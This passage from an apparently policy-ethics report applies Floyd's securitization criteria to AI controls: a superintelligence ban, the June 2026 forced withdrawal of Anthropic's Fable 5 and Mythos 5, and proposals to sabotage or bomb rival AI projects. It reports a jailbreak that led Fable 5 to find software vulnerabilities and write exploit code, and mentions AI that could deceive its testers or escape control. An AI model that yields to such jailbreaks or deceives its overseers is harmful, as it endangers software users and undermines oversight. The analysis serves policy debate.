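Delay may also mean that a ban has to cover more. Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement in late 2025 and thought it would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. They warned that it had to come before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. If models now in use can already do much of that work, limits on training are no longer enough. Governments would also have to control what people do with existing models, which Scher and colleagues concede would be more invasive.

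### Lifting the ban

Under the bill, the ban on superintelligence is permanent, while the pause on advanced AI ends when the new department has its staff and rules. Neither condition requires anyone to show that AI has become safer. A president who favoured the industry could end the pause quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules, and Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the department.

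Scher and colleagues instead make the end of their agreement depend on safety. Before ending it, leaders might require that researchers have spent years solving alignment problems, and that experts agree their methods would work on superintelligence. They might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project. The signatories of the 2025 statement also wanted "strong public buy-in".

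The ban makes some of this evidence hard to collect. Researchers could test their methods on existing models, but a method that controls a weak system may fail on one clever enough to deceive its testers, and the ban forbids building the stronger system to find out. At some point the governing council would have to authorize a risky experiment on incomplete evidence. Since the council would initially consist of the American and Chinese governments, people elsewhere would bear the risk without a vote.

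If nobody ever shows that superintelligence is safe, the bare prohibition could stay in force permanently, as the ban on chemical weapons has, because the prohibition is ordinary law. But governments would have to justify the monitoring of researchers again at regular intervals, with new evidence. The monitoring might also have to become harsher, because if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, inspectors would need to watch smaller and smaller computers. Scher and colleagues themselves say that monitoring consumer computers would not be morally desirable.

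The agreement might also collapse while superintelligence was still dangerous. Leaders who suspected another country of running a secret project would have to either let it continue or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Verdicts on the extraordinary clauses

No published work appears to apply Floyd's criteria one by one to a ban on superintelligence, so these verdicts are this report's own. They are based on the evidence as of December 2026 and cover the harshest domestic clause in each proposal.

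| Criterion | The bill's ban on possessing AI with a precursor trait | The agreement's research ban and monitoring of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Not met, because no existing model is known to threaten humanity's survival | Met if a probability of a few per cent is enough |
| Just referent object | Met | Met |
| Right intention | Met | Depends on whether the United States and China obey the limits they impose on others |
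| Macro-proportionality | Not met, because people would lose useful models for little extra protection | Depends on the chance of catastrophe and on how far the agreement reduces it |
| Chance of success | Not met, because licensing would probably work as well | Depends on whether nearly every state with advanced chips takes part |
| Targeted measures | Not met, because the listed traits cover widely used models | Depends on whether governments use what they learn only to enforce the agreement |
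| Least harm | Not met, because Congress could restrict only new and more capable models | Depends on whether limits on computing would be enough for a time |
| Respect for human rights | Depends on whether people can tell what they may legally possess | Depends on how investigators treat researchers |
| Timely end | Depends on whether Congress has to renew the clause on new evidence | Depends on whether anyone can show that superintelligence is safe while the ban lasts |
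| Return to ordinary politics | Depends on whether licensing replaces the clause | Depends on whether the governing council gives up its powers |
| Restorative measures | Depends on whether owners of confiscated models receive compensation | Depends on whether researchers who lose their work receive compensation |

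## The forced withdrawal of two AI models in June 2026

The Sanders–Casar bill may never become law, but the United States government has already used existing law to force the withdrawal of two of the world's most powerful AI models. It did so nearly three months before the sponsors announced the bill, and it gave almost no public reasons.

The episode began on 2 June 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set out a policy that was supposed to be voluntary. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, agencies would develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models to treat as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose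 to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help to select. One clause rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

On 8 June, a legal analysis in Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required licences anyway unless he cited an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. It predicted that courts would quickly stop him if he tried. Four days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which the order does not mention, to force the withdrawal.

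### Off for nineteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

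On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked for this. RANE (2026) quotes the company's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress think tank, cites a report that officials gave GPT-5.6 the "green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

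### What officials said the danger was

Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. The company says the letter gave no details and that officials told it only verbally about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

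Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

If this is accurate, the jailbreak did not provide a just reason. A model that could help someone shut down a country's power grid and banks might threaten that country's survival, but this jailbreak only let people do what they could already do with other models.

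There may have been another reason for the withdrawal. techyes (2026) cites a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Anthropic's new technology. The White House has not confirmed the report. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote about the jailbreak without mentioning China, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that officials had not raised China in their discussions.

Neither explanation fits the order well. An American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and a flaw in Fable 5's filters was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organizations. A ban on foreigners makes more sense against spies, but the government lifted the ban after Anthropic trained a better filter against the jailbreak, and that filter would not have kept spies out.

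The ban may have covered foreigners simply because export law does. Even so, an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit. They might have applied more directly if the list of controlled items had included a category for AI models, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created one.

### A recall or an emergency measure?

Governments regularly make companies recall dangerous products, and people don't usually call that securitization. The withdrawal also did only modest harm, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days and customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

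But a government that recalls a car normally names the fault, and the manufacturer can dispute it. Here the government stopped people from using a product, and in some cases from doing part of their jobs, because of their nationality and without explaining the danger. Most reasonable people would probably reject that in normal times. Floyd also counts it as exceptional when a state uses its existing security apparatus against a new kind of problem. The order therefore narrowly qualifies as an extraordinary measure.

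In her theory, securitization also involves someone claiming that survival is at stake. The government seems to have made no such claim in public, citing only its national security powers. If that meant the theory did not apply to the order, a government could avoid the criteria by keeping its reasons secret, so it is better to judge the order as if officials had made the claim privately.

### Whether a request would have been enough

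The order did some harm to security. For two weeks, American organizations could not use Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software, and foreign ones waited longer. The improved filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Unless officials knew of a worse danger, the order fails macro-proportionality, because it did this harm and achieved very little. Anyone who wanted to find the same vulnerabilities could have used another model.

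The forced withdrawal also seems to fail the chance-of-success test, since the government could have asked Anthropic to fix the filter. The company had been working closely with officials since April and had let them test the safeguards before the launch. This cooperation is better evidence that asking works than OpenAI's response to a mere request, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to its rival. The Center for American Progress argues that the June order is an implicit threat to every other developer.

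### Motives that outsiders cannot check

There is reason to suspect that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* traces the quarrel to Anthropic's attempt to limit military uses of its models, and one of its contributors doubts that officials were seriously alarmed by Fable 5. Officials also left equally capable models on the market, which suggests that hacking was not their only concern.

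The request to OpenAI, however, suggests that the officials were sincere. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes it to show that Anthropic was not being singled out. Officials who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had little reason to delay its main competitor. The officials also lifted the controls once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak, as sincere officials would. Even the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of Trump, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

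The secrecy is weaker evidence of motive than critics suggest. Suppose an observer thinks officials were as likely to be sincere as spiteful. Suppose also that sincere officials would withhold their reasons 60 per cent of the time, because details about hacking can help hackers, and that spiteful officials would do so 90 per cent of the time. After learning of the secrecy, the observer should lower their estimate of the chance that officials were sincere from 50 to 40 per cent.

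But secrecy makes it very hard to apply Floyd's criteria. Her standard is evidence-relative, so officials with good secret evidence of a grave threat had a just reason even if nobody else could tell. If outsiders had to assume such evidence exists, however, any government could pass the test by classifying its files. Floyd wants journalists and voters to use her criteria to hold governments to account, which they can do only if the burden of proof is on the government.

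Officials could meet that burden without publishing anything dangerous. A judge or a congressional committee could examine the evidence in private and report whether it supported the order. The government could also describe how serious a jailbreak is without explaining how it works. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
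- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. But companies that sell AI have an interest in low scores, so an independent body should do the scoring.

### National advantage and human safety

Whether forcing the withdrawal was just depends partly on what the government was trying to protect. Americans who depend on hospitals and banks are a just referent object, but a national lead in the AI industry is not, because it isn't a basic human need.

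Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to classify official language. They coded 25 American speech acts, including official documents, statements by technical organizations and news articles. Using a distinction much like Corry's, they counted language as threat-based when speakers identified an adversary, stressed urgency and defended exceptional measures, and as risk-based when speakers proposed precautions such as regulation and monitoring.

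Speakers mentioned risk alongside both regulation (66 times) and militarization (27 times). They mentioned an adversary alongside militarization 18 times, but alongside regulation only once. They never mentioned catastrophe alongside militarization. Technical organizations mostly described AI as a danger to all humanity, whereas government bodies tended to focus on the nation.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mainly risk-based. Their study predates Trump's order, but their indicators suggest that its statement of purpose is mainly threat-based. The statement refers to "adversaries" and "threats to our country", and the word "risk" appears in the order only in "insider-risk". The order also aims to enhance America's "global AI dominance". When the models returned, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked to ensure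 Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

But the order also provides for defending rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and its main tools, tests and early access, are forms of risk management. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Word counts cannot show which purpose mattered more on 12 June.

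The purpose of the withdrawal was probably not to protect humanity. The order does not mention extinction or AI that escapes human control, and officials did not publicly claim that Fable 5 posed such a danger. Right intention requires officials to protect the referent object they have named, so the expert estimates of an AI catastrophe cannot justify the withdrawal.

### How a temporary order became a standing system

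The order ended on 30 June, but no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful, so the Commerce Department could send a similar letter to any AI company at any time.

When the models returned, Anthropic also made lasting commitments to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for government testing. In July, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the administration began deciding which organizations could use the newest models early, a choice companies had previously made. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. That may be literally true, but it means little if companies always wait until officials are satisfied.

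Officials finished the rules for the voluntary system by 1 August and explained them to the leading companies, but did not publish them. In an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the rules cover, who has seen them, and whether they prevent companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would directly affect safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5 before its release.

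The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued to obtain the rules, the legal authority behind them and the list of trusted partners. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework itself. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that officials had reached an agreement with the group in September.

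This secrecy is harder to excuse than the secrecy in June, because disclosing the system's legal basis would not help a hacker the way describing a jailbreak might. The Center for American Progress imagines a government secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody has shown that this happened, but voters could not find out while the list of partners is secret.

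Fiona de Londras's objection about permanent counterterrorism law fits this development well. Governments built that law at several levels at once. A state could gain new powers by getting an international body to require them and then telling its own legislature that it had no choice, a tactic called "jumping scales". In her response to Floyd, de Londras adds that such measures should not be called ordinary politics, because they leave national legislatures little to decide.

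The system of AI controls also has several levels: a presidential order, a department's use of export law, promises by companies and a draft industry standard that Anthropic hopes will become a template for other countries. In one respect this system is harder to challenge than the counterterrorism regime, whose Security Council resolutions are published, because an AI company's promise to the government can bind the company in practice without any law for a court to examine.

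Floyd concedes that permanent measures need their own principles, with more weight on fair procedure. She also raises the possibility of turning moral criteria into law that courts would enforce. These suggestions would deal with the AI testing system better than her existing criteria do. Testing a model for 30 days does little harm, so the system might never count as extraordinary under those criteria, but its secret rules and secret partners would fail almost any test of fair procedure.

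Congress could correct this with an ordinary law. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Such a law would let officials act quickly against a dangerous model but require them to explain their decision soon afterwards.

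### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and limit further work to a small team in contact with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They did not name the codes or announce a pause, but they had restricted access to the findings.

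The case for secrecy is much stronger here than in June, because anyone who learned the method might be able to use it before banks and governments changed their codes. Outsiders also know what kind of danger it is, and they don't have to rely on the companies' word alone. According to The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after the Americans briefed it. Officials could have had the June evidence checked the same way.

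A request is ordinary politics as long as the companies are free to refuse. After June, they might reasonably doubt that they are.

### Verdicts on the withdrawal

No published work appears to apply Floyd's criteria to this episode. These verdicts on the order of 12 June and its aftermath are not hers.

| Criterion | On the public evidence | If a group linked to China had access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
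| Just reason | Not met, because weaker models could do the same things | Depends on whether the group was likely to use it for a devastating attack |
| Just referent object | Depends on whether officials were protecting people or a national lead | Depends on whether officials were protecting people or a national lead |
| Right intention | Depends on what officials' private records show | Depends on what officials' private records show |
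| Macro-proportionality | Not met | Depends on how much damage the group could have done |
| Chance of success | Not met, because a request would probably have worked | Depends on whether Anthropic could have shut out the group by itself |
| Targeted measures | Not met, because Americans could use the jailbreak too | Depends on whether officials had reason to suspect other foreign users |
| Least harm | Not met, because vetted organizations lost a defensive tool | Depends on whether those organizations were the source of the leak |
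| Respect for human rights | Depends on whether foreign employees could challenge the order | Depends on whether foreign employees could challenge the order |
| Timely end | Not met, because an unjust measure must end immediately | Met if the group had lost its access by 30 June |
| Return to ordinary politics | Not met, because a system with secret rules replaced the order | Not met, because a system with secret rules replaced the order |
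| Restorative measures | Depends on whether companies get published rules and a right of appeal | Depends on whether companies get published rules and a right of appeal |

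## Sabotage and military strikes against AI projects

The Commerce Department could switch off Anthropic's models with a letter because Anthropic is an American company. A letter from the American or Chinese government would not stop a laboratory in the other country. Two proposals rely on force instead. Under one, rival states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Under the other, an alliance of states enforces a worldwide ban with air strikes.

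### Two cases for force

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred the nuclear powers from attacking one another. They predict that no great power would stand by if a rival seemed about to build superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which could kill everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate other states. They most fear a project in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors, and they expect people to lose control if anyone runs such a project at full speed.

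Rivals would respond in steps: spying, secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider strikes possible but "likely unnecessary". To make the standoff safer, they propose that states explain the steps in advance, build data centres far from cities, spare those that only serve consumers, and accept inspections. They also want states to keep advanced chips away from extremists and rogue regimes, because deterrence works only on rational actors. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

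Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for air strikes in an essay for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published the draft agreement on superintelligence. He called for countries to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and to track every chip sold. If intelligence showed that a country outside such an agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban.

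Yudkowsky would act when a country builds a cluster, while Hendrycks and colleagues would wait until its project looks destabilizing. Attacking an unfinished data center would probably kill fewer people, but the evidence of danger would be weaker, since the same chips can run a harmless chatbot. Yudkowsky would also attack a country that never signed the agreement. Such a country would have broken no promise, so the danger alone would have to justify the strike.

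Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid. Like Yudkowsky, they expect countries to break any treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

### Which steps need a just cause

Floyd's theory covers measures that a state takes, so a threat that works without being carried out falls outside it. But a threat deters only if the state is prepared to act on it. A government that adopts either proposal should therefore be able to justify the attack as well as the threat.

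Spying on foreign rivals is ordinary politics, since intelligence services do it all the time, but sabotage is an extraordinary measure. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, Floyd treats routine defence of computer networks as ordinary and planting malware on an aggressor's systems as extraordinary. Air strikes are harder to classify, because she leaves force short of war to just war theory but also lists air strikes among possible emergency measures. Her criteria can still be applied to a strike, but just war theory would also require legitimate authority and last resort, which she drops as conditions for permission to act.

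Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. This may predict accurately how states will behave, but it is a poor rule for deciding when sabotage is justified, because frightened governments can believe a great deal on little evidence. Floyd's just-reason test requires evidence about the particular project. Experts who put the risk from superintelligence at a few per cent have not said that any particular data centre is about to produce a superintelligence.

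The two dangers also give states different rights. An AI that escapes control threatens everyone's life, so any government may protect its people from it. Domination mainly threatens a political order, which in Floyd's theory deserves protection only if it meets a minimum of its people's basic needs, including autonomy, and respects the basic needs of outsiders. One-party rule allows people little autonomy, so if an American project threatened only the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power, China would probably have no just cause. It would have one if American domination endangered the health or autonomy of the Chinese people. Deterrence, however, works only if both sides can make credible threats, whatever kind of government they have.

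The rule that lethal force may be used only against lethal threats also applies here. It does not rule out a deadly strike to prevent extinction, but it does rule out one to prevent domination, unless the dominant state would probably go on to kill people.

*Just Conduct in Securitization* (Floyd 2019) discusses whether securitization and counter-securitization can both be just at the same time. AI projects could produce such a case. Suppose one country has good evidence that its neighbour's project will escape control, while the neighbour has good evidence, which it keeps secret, that the project is safe. The first country could have a just reason to attack, and the neighbour could have a just reason to defend itself. Inspections might prevent that conflict by giving both governments the same evidence.

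### Broken models, blackouts and bombs

Secret sabotage usually kills nobody, so it seems the mildest of the attacks, but corrupting a model's training may leave a model with faults its developers do not understand. This could make matters worse if the danger is that people will lose control of an AI. The least-harm criterion therefore favours stopping the training, which leaves no new model, over corrupting it.

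Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI training is unpredictable even without interference, which helps to conceal sabotage. This unpredictability also means that a developer could mistake an accident for an attack, and its government could retaliate against a country that had done nothing.

Open cyberattacks can kill people. The steps that Hendrycks and colleagues describe include attacks on power plants that supply data centres, and those plants may also supply homes and hospitals. If a blackout would probably kill patients, the attack should count as lethal force even though nobody fires a weapon. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may also store medical records or process wages, and the targeting criterion requires the attacker to avoid disrupting those services as far as possible.

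A missile strike on a data centre would kill technicians, guards and cleaners. Building data centres in remote places would protect the neighbours but not the staff. The just war theorist Michael Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers in their factories, because their work directly supplies the fighting, but not in their homes. An engineer who trains a dangerous AI is a little like a munitions worker, but may sincerely believe the work is safe. A cleaner contributes almost nothing to it. An attacker who wants to destroy chips does not need to kill anyone, and a public warning would let all the staff leave, so a strike without warning would normally fail the least-harm test.

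### Prevention and the lesson of Iraq

Just war theorists distinguish pre-emptive war, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive war, against a danger that is still growing. Many accept pre-emptive war but reject preventive war, because evidence about a distant danger is weaker, there is more time for other remedies, and nearly every state could find a rival whose growth it fears. Walzer would allow a state to strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited.

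An AI project could meet the last two conditions without the first, because its builders may intend no harm. Intention matters less when an accident could kill everyone, since the victims would die either way. The best argument for acting early is that a country may be unable to defend itself once a superintelligence escapes, whereas it can still fight back after an invasion begins.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The American and British governments justified it by citing Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

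Under Floyd's evidence-relative standard, the absence of weapons does not by itself prove that the governments lacked a just reason. Their conduct before the war counts more heavily against them. UN inspectors were already in Iraq, and their head had said they needed months, not years, but the invasion ended their work. As with the asteroid that might have hit Earth in 2032, better evidence was on its way, and there was time to wait for it.

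Two of the mistakes over Iraq would be easy to repeat with AI. American officials said a shipment of aluminium tubes was for enriching uranium, when it was for ordinary rockets. It is just as hard to tell what AI chips are for. Many people also took Saddam's long obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding something. An AI company that refuses inspection might only be protecting its trade secrets.

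Refraining from a preventive attack has sometimes turned out better than people feared. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals, and neither has started a nuclear war. But the Cuban missile crisis came close to nuclear war, so luck may explain part of this record.

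### How escalation could cancel the benefit

The United States and China, the countries most likely to build superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack on one of them could lead to a wider war. NATO accepts that a cyberattack can trigger its members' duty to defend one another, but *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* notes that it is unclear whether the members would respond only with cyberattacks or also with conventional weapons.

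Nobody knows how much a strike on a data centre would raise the chance of nuclear war, so the following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a nuclear war would kill four billion people, half of humanity, and that an AI project has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. Destroying the project's data centre might cut that chance only to 4.5 per cent, because the country could rebuild and other countries would carry on. The strike would then save 40 million lives on average (0.5 per cent of eight billion). But if it also raised the chance of nuclear war by one percentage point, it would cause 40 million deaths on average (1 per cent of four billion), which would cancel the entire benefit.

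| Chance of extinction without a strike | Extra chance of nuclear war that cancels the benefit (strike cuts the risk by a tenth) | Extra chance of nuclear war that cancels the benefit (strike halves the risk) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.38% (superforecasters' median) | 0.08 percentage points | 0.38 percentage points |
| 5% (surveyed AI researchers' median) | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| 20% (Bengio) | 4 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
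| 95% (close to Yudkowsky's view) | 19 percentage points | 95 percentage points |

These estimates are for AI in general, so they probably overstate the danger from a single project. The table also assumes that the strike reduces the risk permanently. A strike that only postponed a 5 per cent chance of extinction by two years would gain 800 million years of life on average. A nuclear war that killed four billion people, with an average of 40 years left to live, would take away 160 billion. Raising the chance of such a war by half a percentage point would therefore cancel the benefit.

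Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical catastrophe more than the nuclear war his remedy might cause. That position is consistent with his estimate of the risk from AI. A reader's comment on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* identifies the size of that risk as the real disagreement. According to the comment, most people would call his proposal deranged if the risk were about 1 per cent, but would support it at 50 per cent or more. The comment leaves out how much a strike would reduce the risk, which matters just as much.

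Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to be about as careful with the risk of losing control of AI as the physicist Arthur Compton was before the first atomic test, when he set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A strike that added one percentage point to the chance of nuclear war would fall far short of that standard, even allowing for the people who would survive the war. This suggests that a government should have to justify the risk of attacking by the same standard it applies to the risk it wants to remove, although the comparison is not quite fair, because leaving the project alone is dangerous too.

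A strike on a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally would be much less likely to end in nuclear war, so it might pass macro-proportionality more easily. But such a country is also less likely to be leading the AI race.

### Doubts about deterrence

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts, with good reason, that the threat of sabotage can deter states from building superintelligence as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attacks. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, but to stop superintelligence it has to notice the danger and attack in time. The warning signs may be faint. For example, AI's share of Anthropic's research grew sharply within months, a change that satellites could not have detected.

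MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that Yudkowsky's proposal assumes outsiders can monitor and interrupt AI progress at some level, and that interrupting it there prevents smarter-than-human AI. Deterrence by sabotage needs much the same assumption. The assumption is fairly safe while the most advanced training requires enormous data centres, but it becomes less safe as better algorithms, which bombing cannot destroy, reduce the computing that training needs.

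Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect a large AI project by building it underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and the site would still be vulnerable to hacking and betrayal. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's work and report only whether the rival broke the rules. This would help when projects become smaller, provided that both sides trusted the inspecting AI.

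Replying to the debate in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right precautions can turn this tendency into stable deterrence. If they are right about the tendency, critics cannot compare their proposal with a world in which nobody considers an attack. This is a good argument for inspections, clear warnings and remote data centres, all of which are ordinary politics. It does not justify the attacks, because a state may be likely to attack without having a right to do so.

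### Would extinction suspend the rules?

Walzer himself allows an exception to the protection of civilians. As Lund (2011) summarizes the doctrine in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, a nation fighting a just war may attack enemy civilians indiscriminately if this is necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat. Walzer's main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when it had few other ways to fight back and a Nazi victory seemed close. He does not excuse the bombing that continued after that danger had passed.

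The exception does not depend on the enemy's crimes in battle. Benbaji explains in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Walzer would have allowed the bombing even if the Nazis had obeyed the rules of war, because of the murderous regime they would have established afterwards. Benbaji adds that, in making this argument, Walzer concedes that the bombing violated its victims' rights.

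Lund defends the doctrine as tightly limited. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds it too vague and proposes a stricter threshold. Human extinction would surely be grave enough for either, but Walzer's test also requires that the catastrophe be imminent and that killing civilians be necessary to prevent it. No AI project was known to be close to causing extinction in December 2026, and destroying a data centre does not require bombing a city. The exception would matter mainly for the wider hostilities in the last step of MAIM, where a state might threaten a rival's population to make the rival give up its project.

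*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* considers whether the doctrine applies neutrally, so that enemies could also invoke it. If it does, a government that attacks civilians to stop a rival's AI must accept that the rival could do the same. Each would have to trust the other's estimate of the danger, although experts disagree widely about it.

Floyd's rules may also have exceptions. In *Just Conduct in Securitization*, she includes life, freedom from torture and freedom from arbitrary detention among the core human rights that officials must not totally disregard, and briefly considers moral exemptions from the conduct rules. In her 2019 book, she maintains that "torture is sometimes morally permissible", a remark McDonald singles out in his review. That claim is hard to reconcile with her later view, in *The Duty to Secure*, that torture remains wrong even as a last resort.

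If her theory allows any exemptions, a threat of extinction is an obvious candidate. But the number of lives at stake cannot be enough by itself, because officials who looked only at expected deaths could suspend the rules for almost any extinction risk and never restore them. An exemption would be safer if it also required strong evidence that the catastrophe was probable and imminent, and that nothing less harmful would prevent it. Anyone who relied on it should still have to answer for the harm before a court or an independent inquiry.

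### Verdicts on sabotage and strikes

No published work appears to apply Floyd's criteria to attacks on AI projects, so these verdicts are not hers. They apply to a case in which the attacker cites the danger of losing control of AI and the target is in a country with nuclear weapons.

| Criterion | Cyberattack that stops a model's training | Air strike on the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Just reason | Depends on evidence that this particular project is close to dangerous superintelligence | Depends on evidence that this particular project is close to dangerous superintelligence |
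| Just referent object | Met | Met |
| Right intention | Depends on whether the attacker also stops its own equally dangerous projects | Depends on whether the attacker also stops its own equally dangerous projects |
| Macro-proportionality | Depends on how likely the other country is to retaliate | Not met, unless extinction is much more probable than most experts think |
| Chance of success | Depends on whether negotiated inspections would work as well | Not met while a cyberattack would work as well |
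| Targeted measures | Depends on whether the attack spares the data centre's other users | Depends on whether the data centre has other users |
| Least harm | Depends on whether the attack avoids blackouts and leaves no faulty model in use | Not met without a warning that lets the staff leave |
| Respect for human rights | Met if the attack is unlikely to kill anyone | Depends on whether the staff and neighbours can reach safety |
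| Timely end | Depends on whether inspectors can confirm that the project has stopped | Depends on whether inspectors can confirm that the project has stopped |
| Return to ordinary politics | Depends on whether a verified agreement replaces the threat of sabotage | Depends on whether the two countries can avoid further fighting |
| Restorative measures | Depends on whether the attacker compensates bystanders | Depends on whether the attacker compensates bystanders and the families of the dead |

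## Civil disobedience and sabotage by private groups

Some people who fear AI or climate change think governments have failed to protect them, and a few have broken the law in response. Floyd's theory can permit such lawbreaking. It has no criterion of legitimate authority, because she accepts that groups other than states can securitize. A private group therefore has to pass the same tests as a government.

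### When private groups may act

Floyd allows private groups to take emergency measures when a state fails in its duty to protect people from a real existential threat, including when the state itself is the threat. In *White Supremacy as an Existential Threat*, the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale quotes Floyd's list of these measures: secession, civil disobedience, sabotage and resistance. Floyd's examples are small organizations, such as the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society, which obstructs whaling ships.

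Wolfendale applies the theory to Black Lives Matter, a much larger and looser movement. She argues that it qualifies because it organizes action to protect African Americans, and because Floyd does not require a group to represent everyone it acts for.

Wolfendale defines white supremacy as a system that favours white people, whatever individuals believe. Police officers who use excessive force against African Americans intend harm, while prosecutors and judges who punish African Americans more severely than white people may not intend the harm they cause. Unequal health care makes diseases more dangerous, even though nobody created the diseases. Black women, for example, are two to three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy-related causes. Wolfendale concludes that white supremacy is an existential threat in Floyd's sense because it denies African Americans the physical security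 and health care that a minimally decent life requires.

She also thinks private groups will usually pass the macro-proportionality test more easily than states, because they have less power to do harm. But the test compares harm with good, and private groups also have less power to do good.

### Resistance that will probably fail

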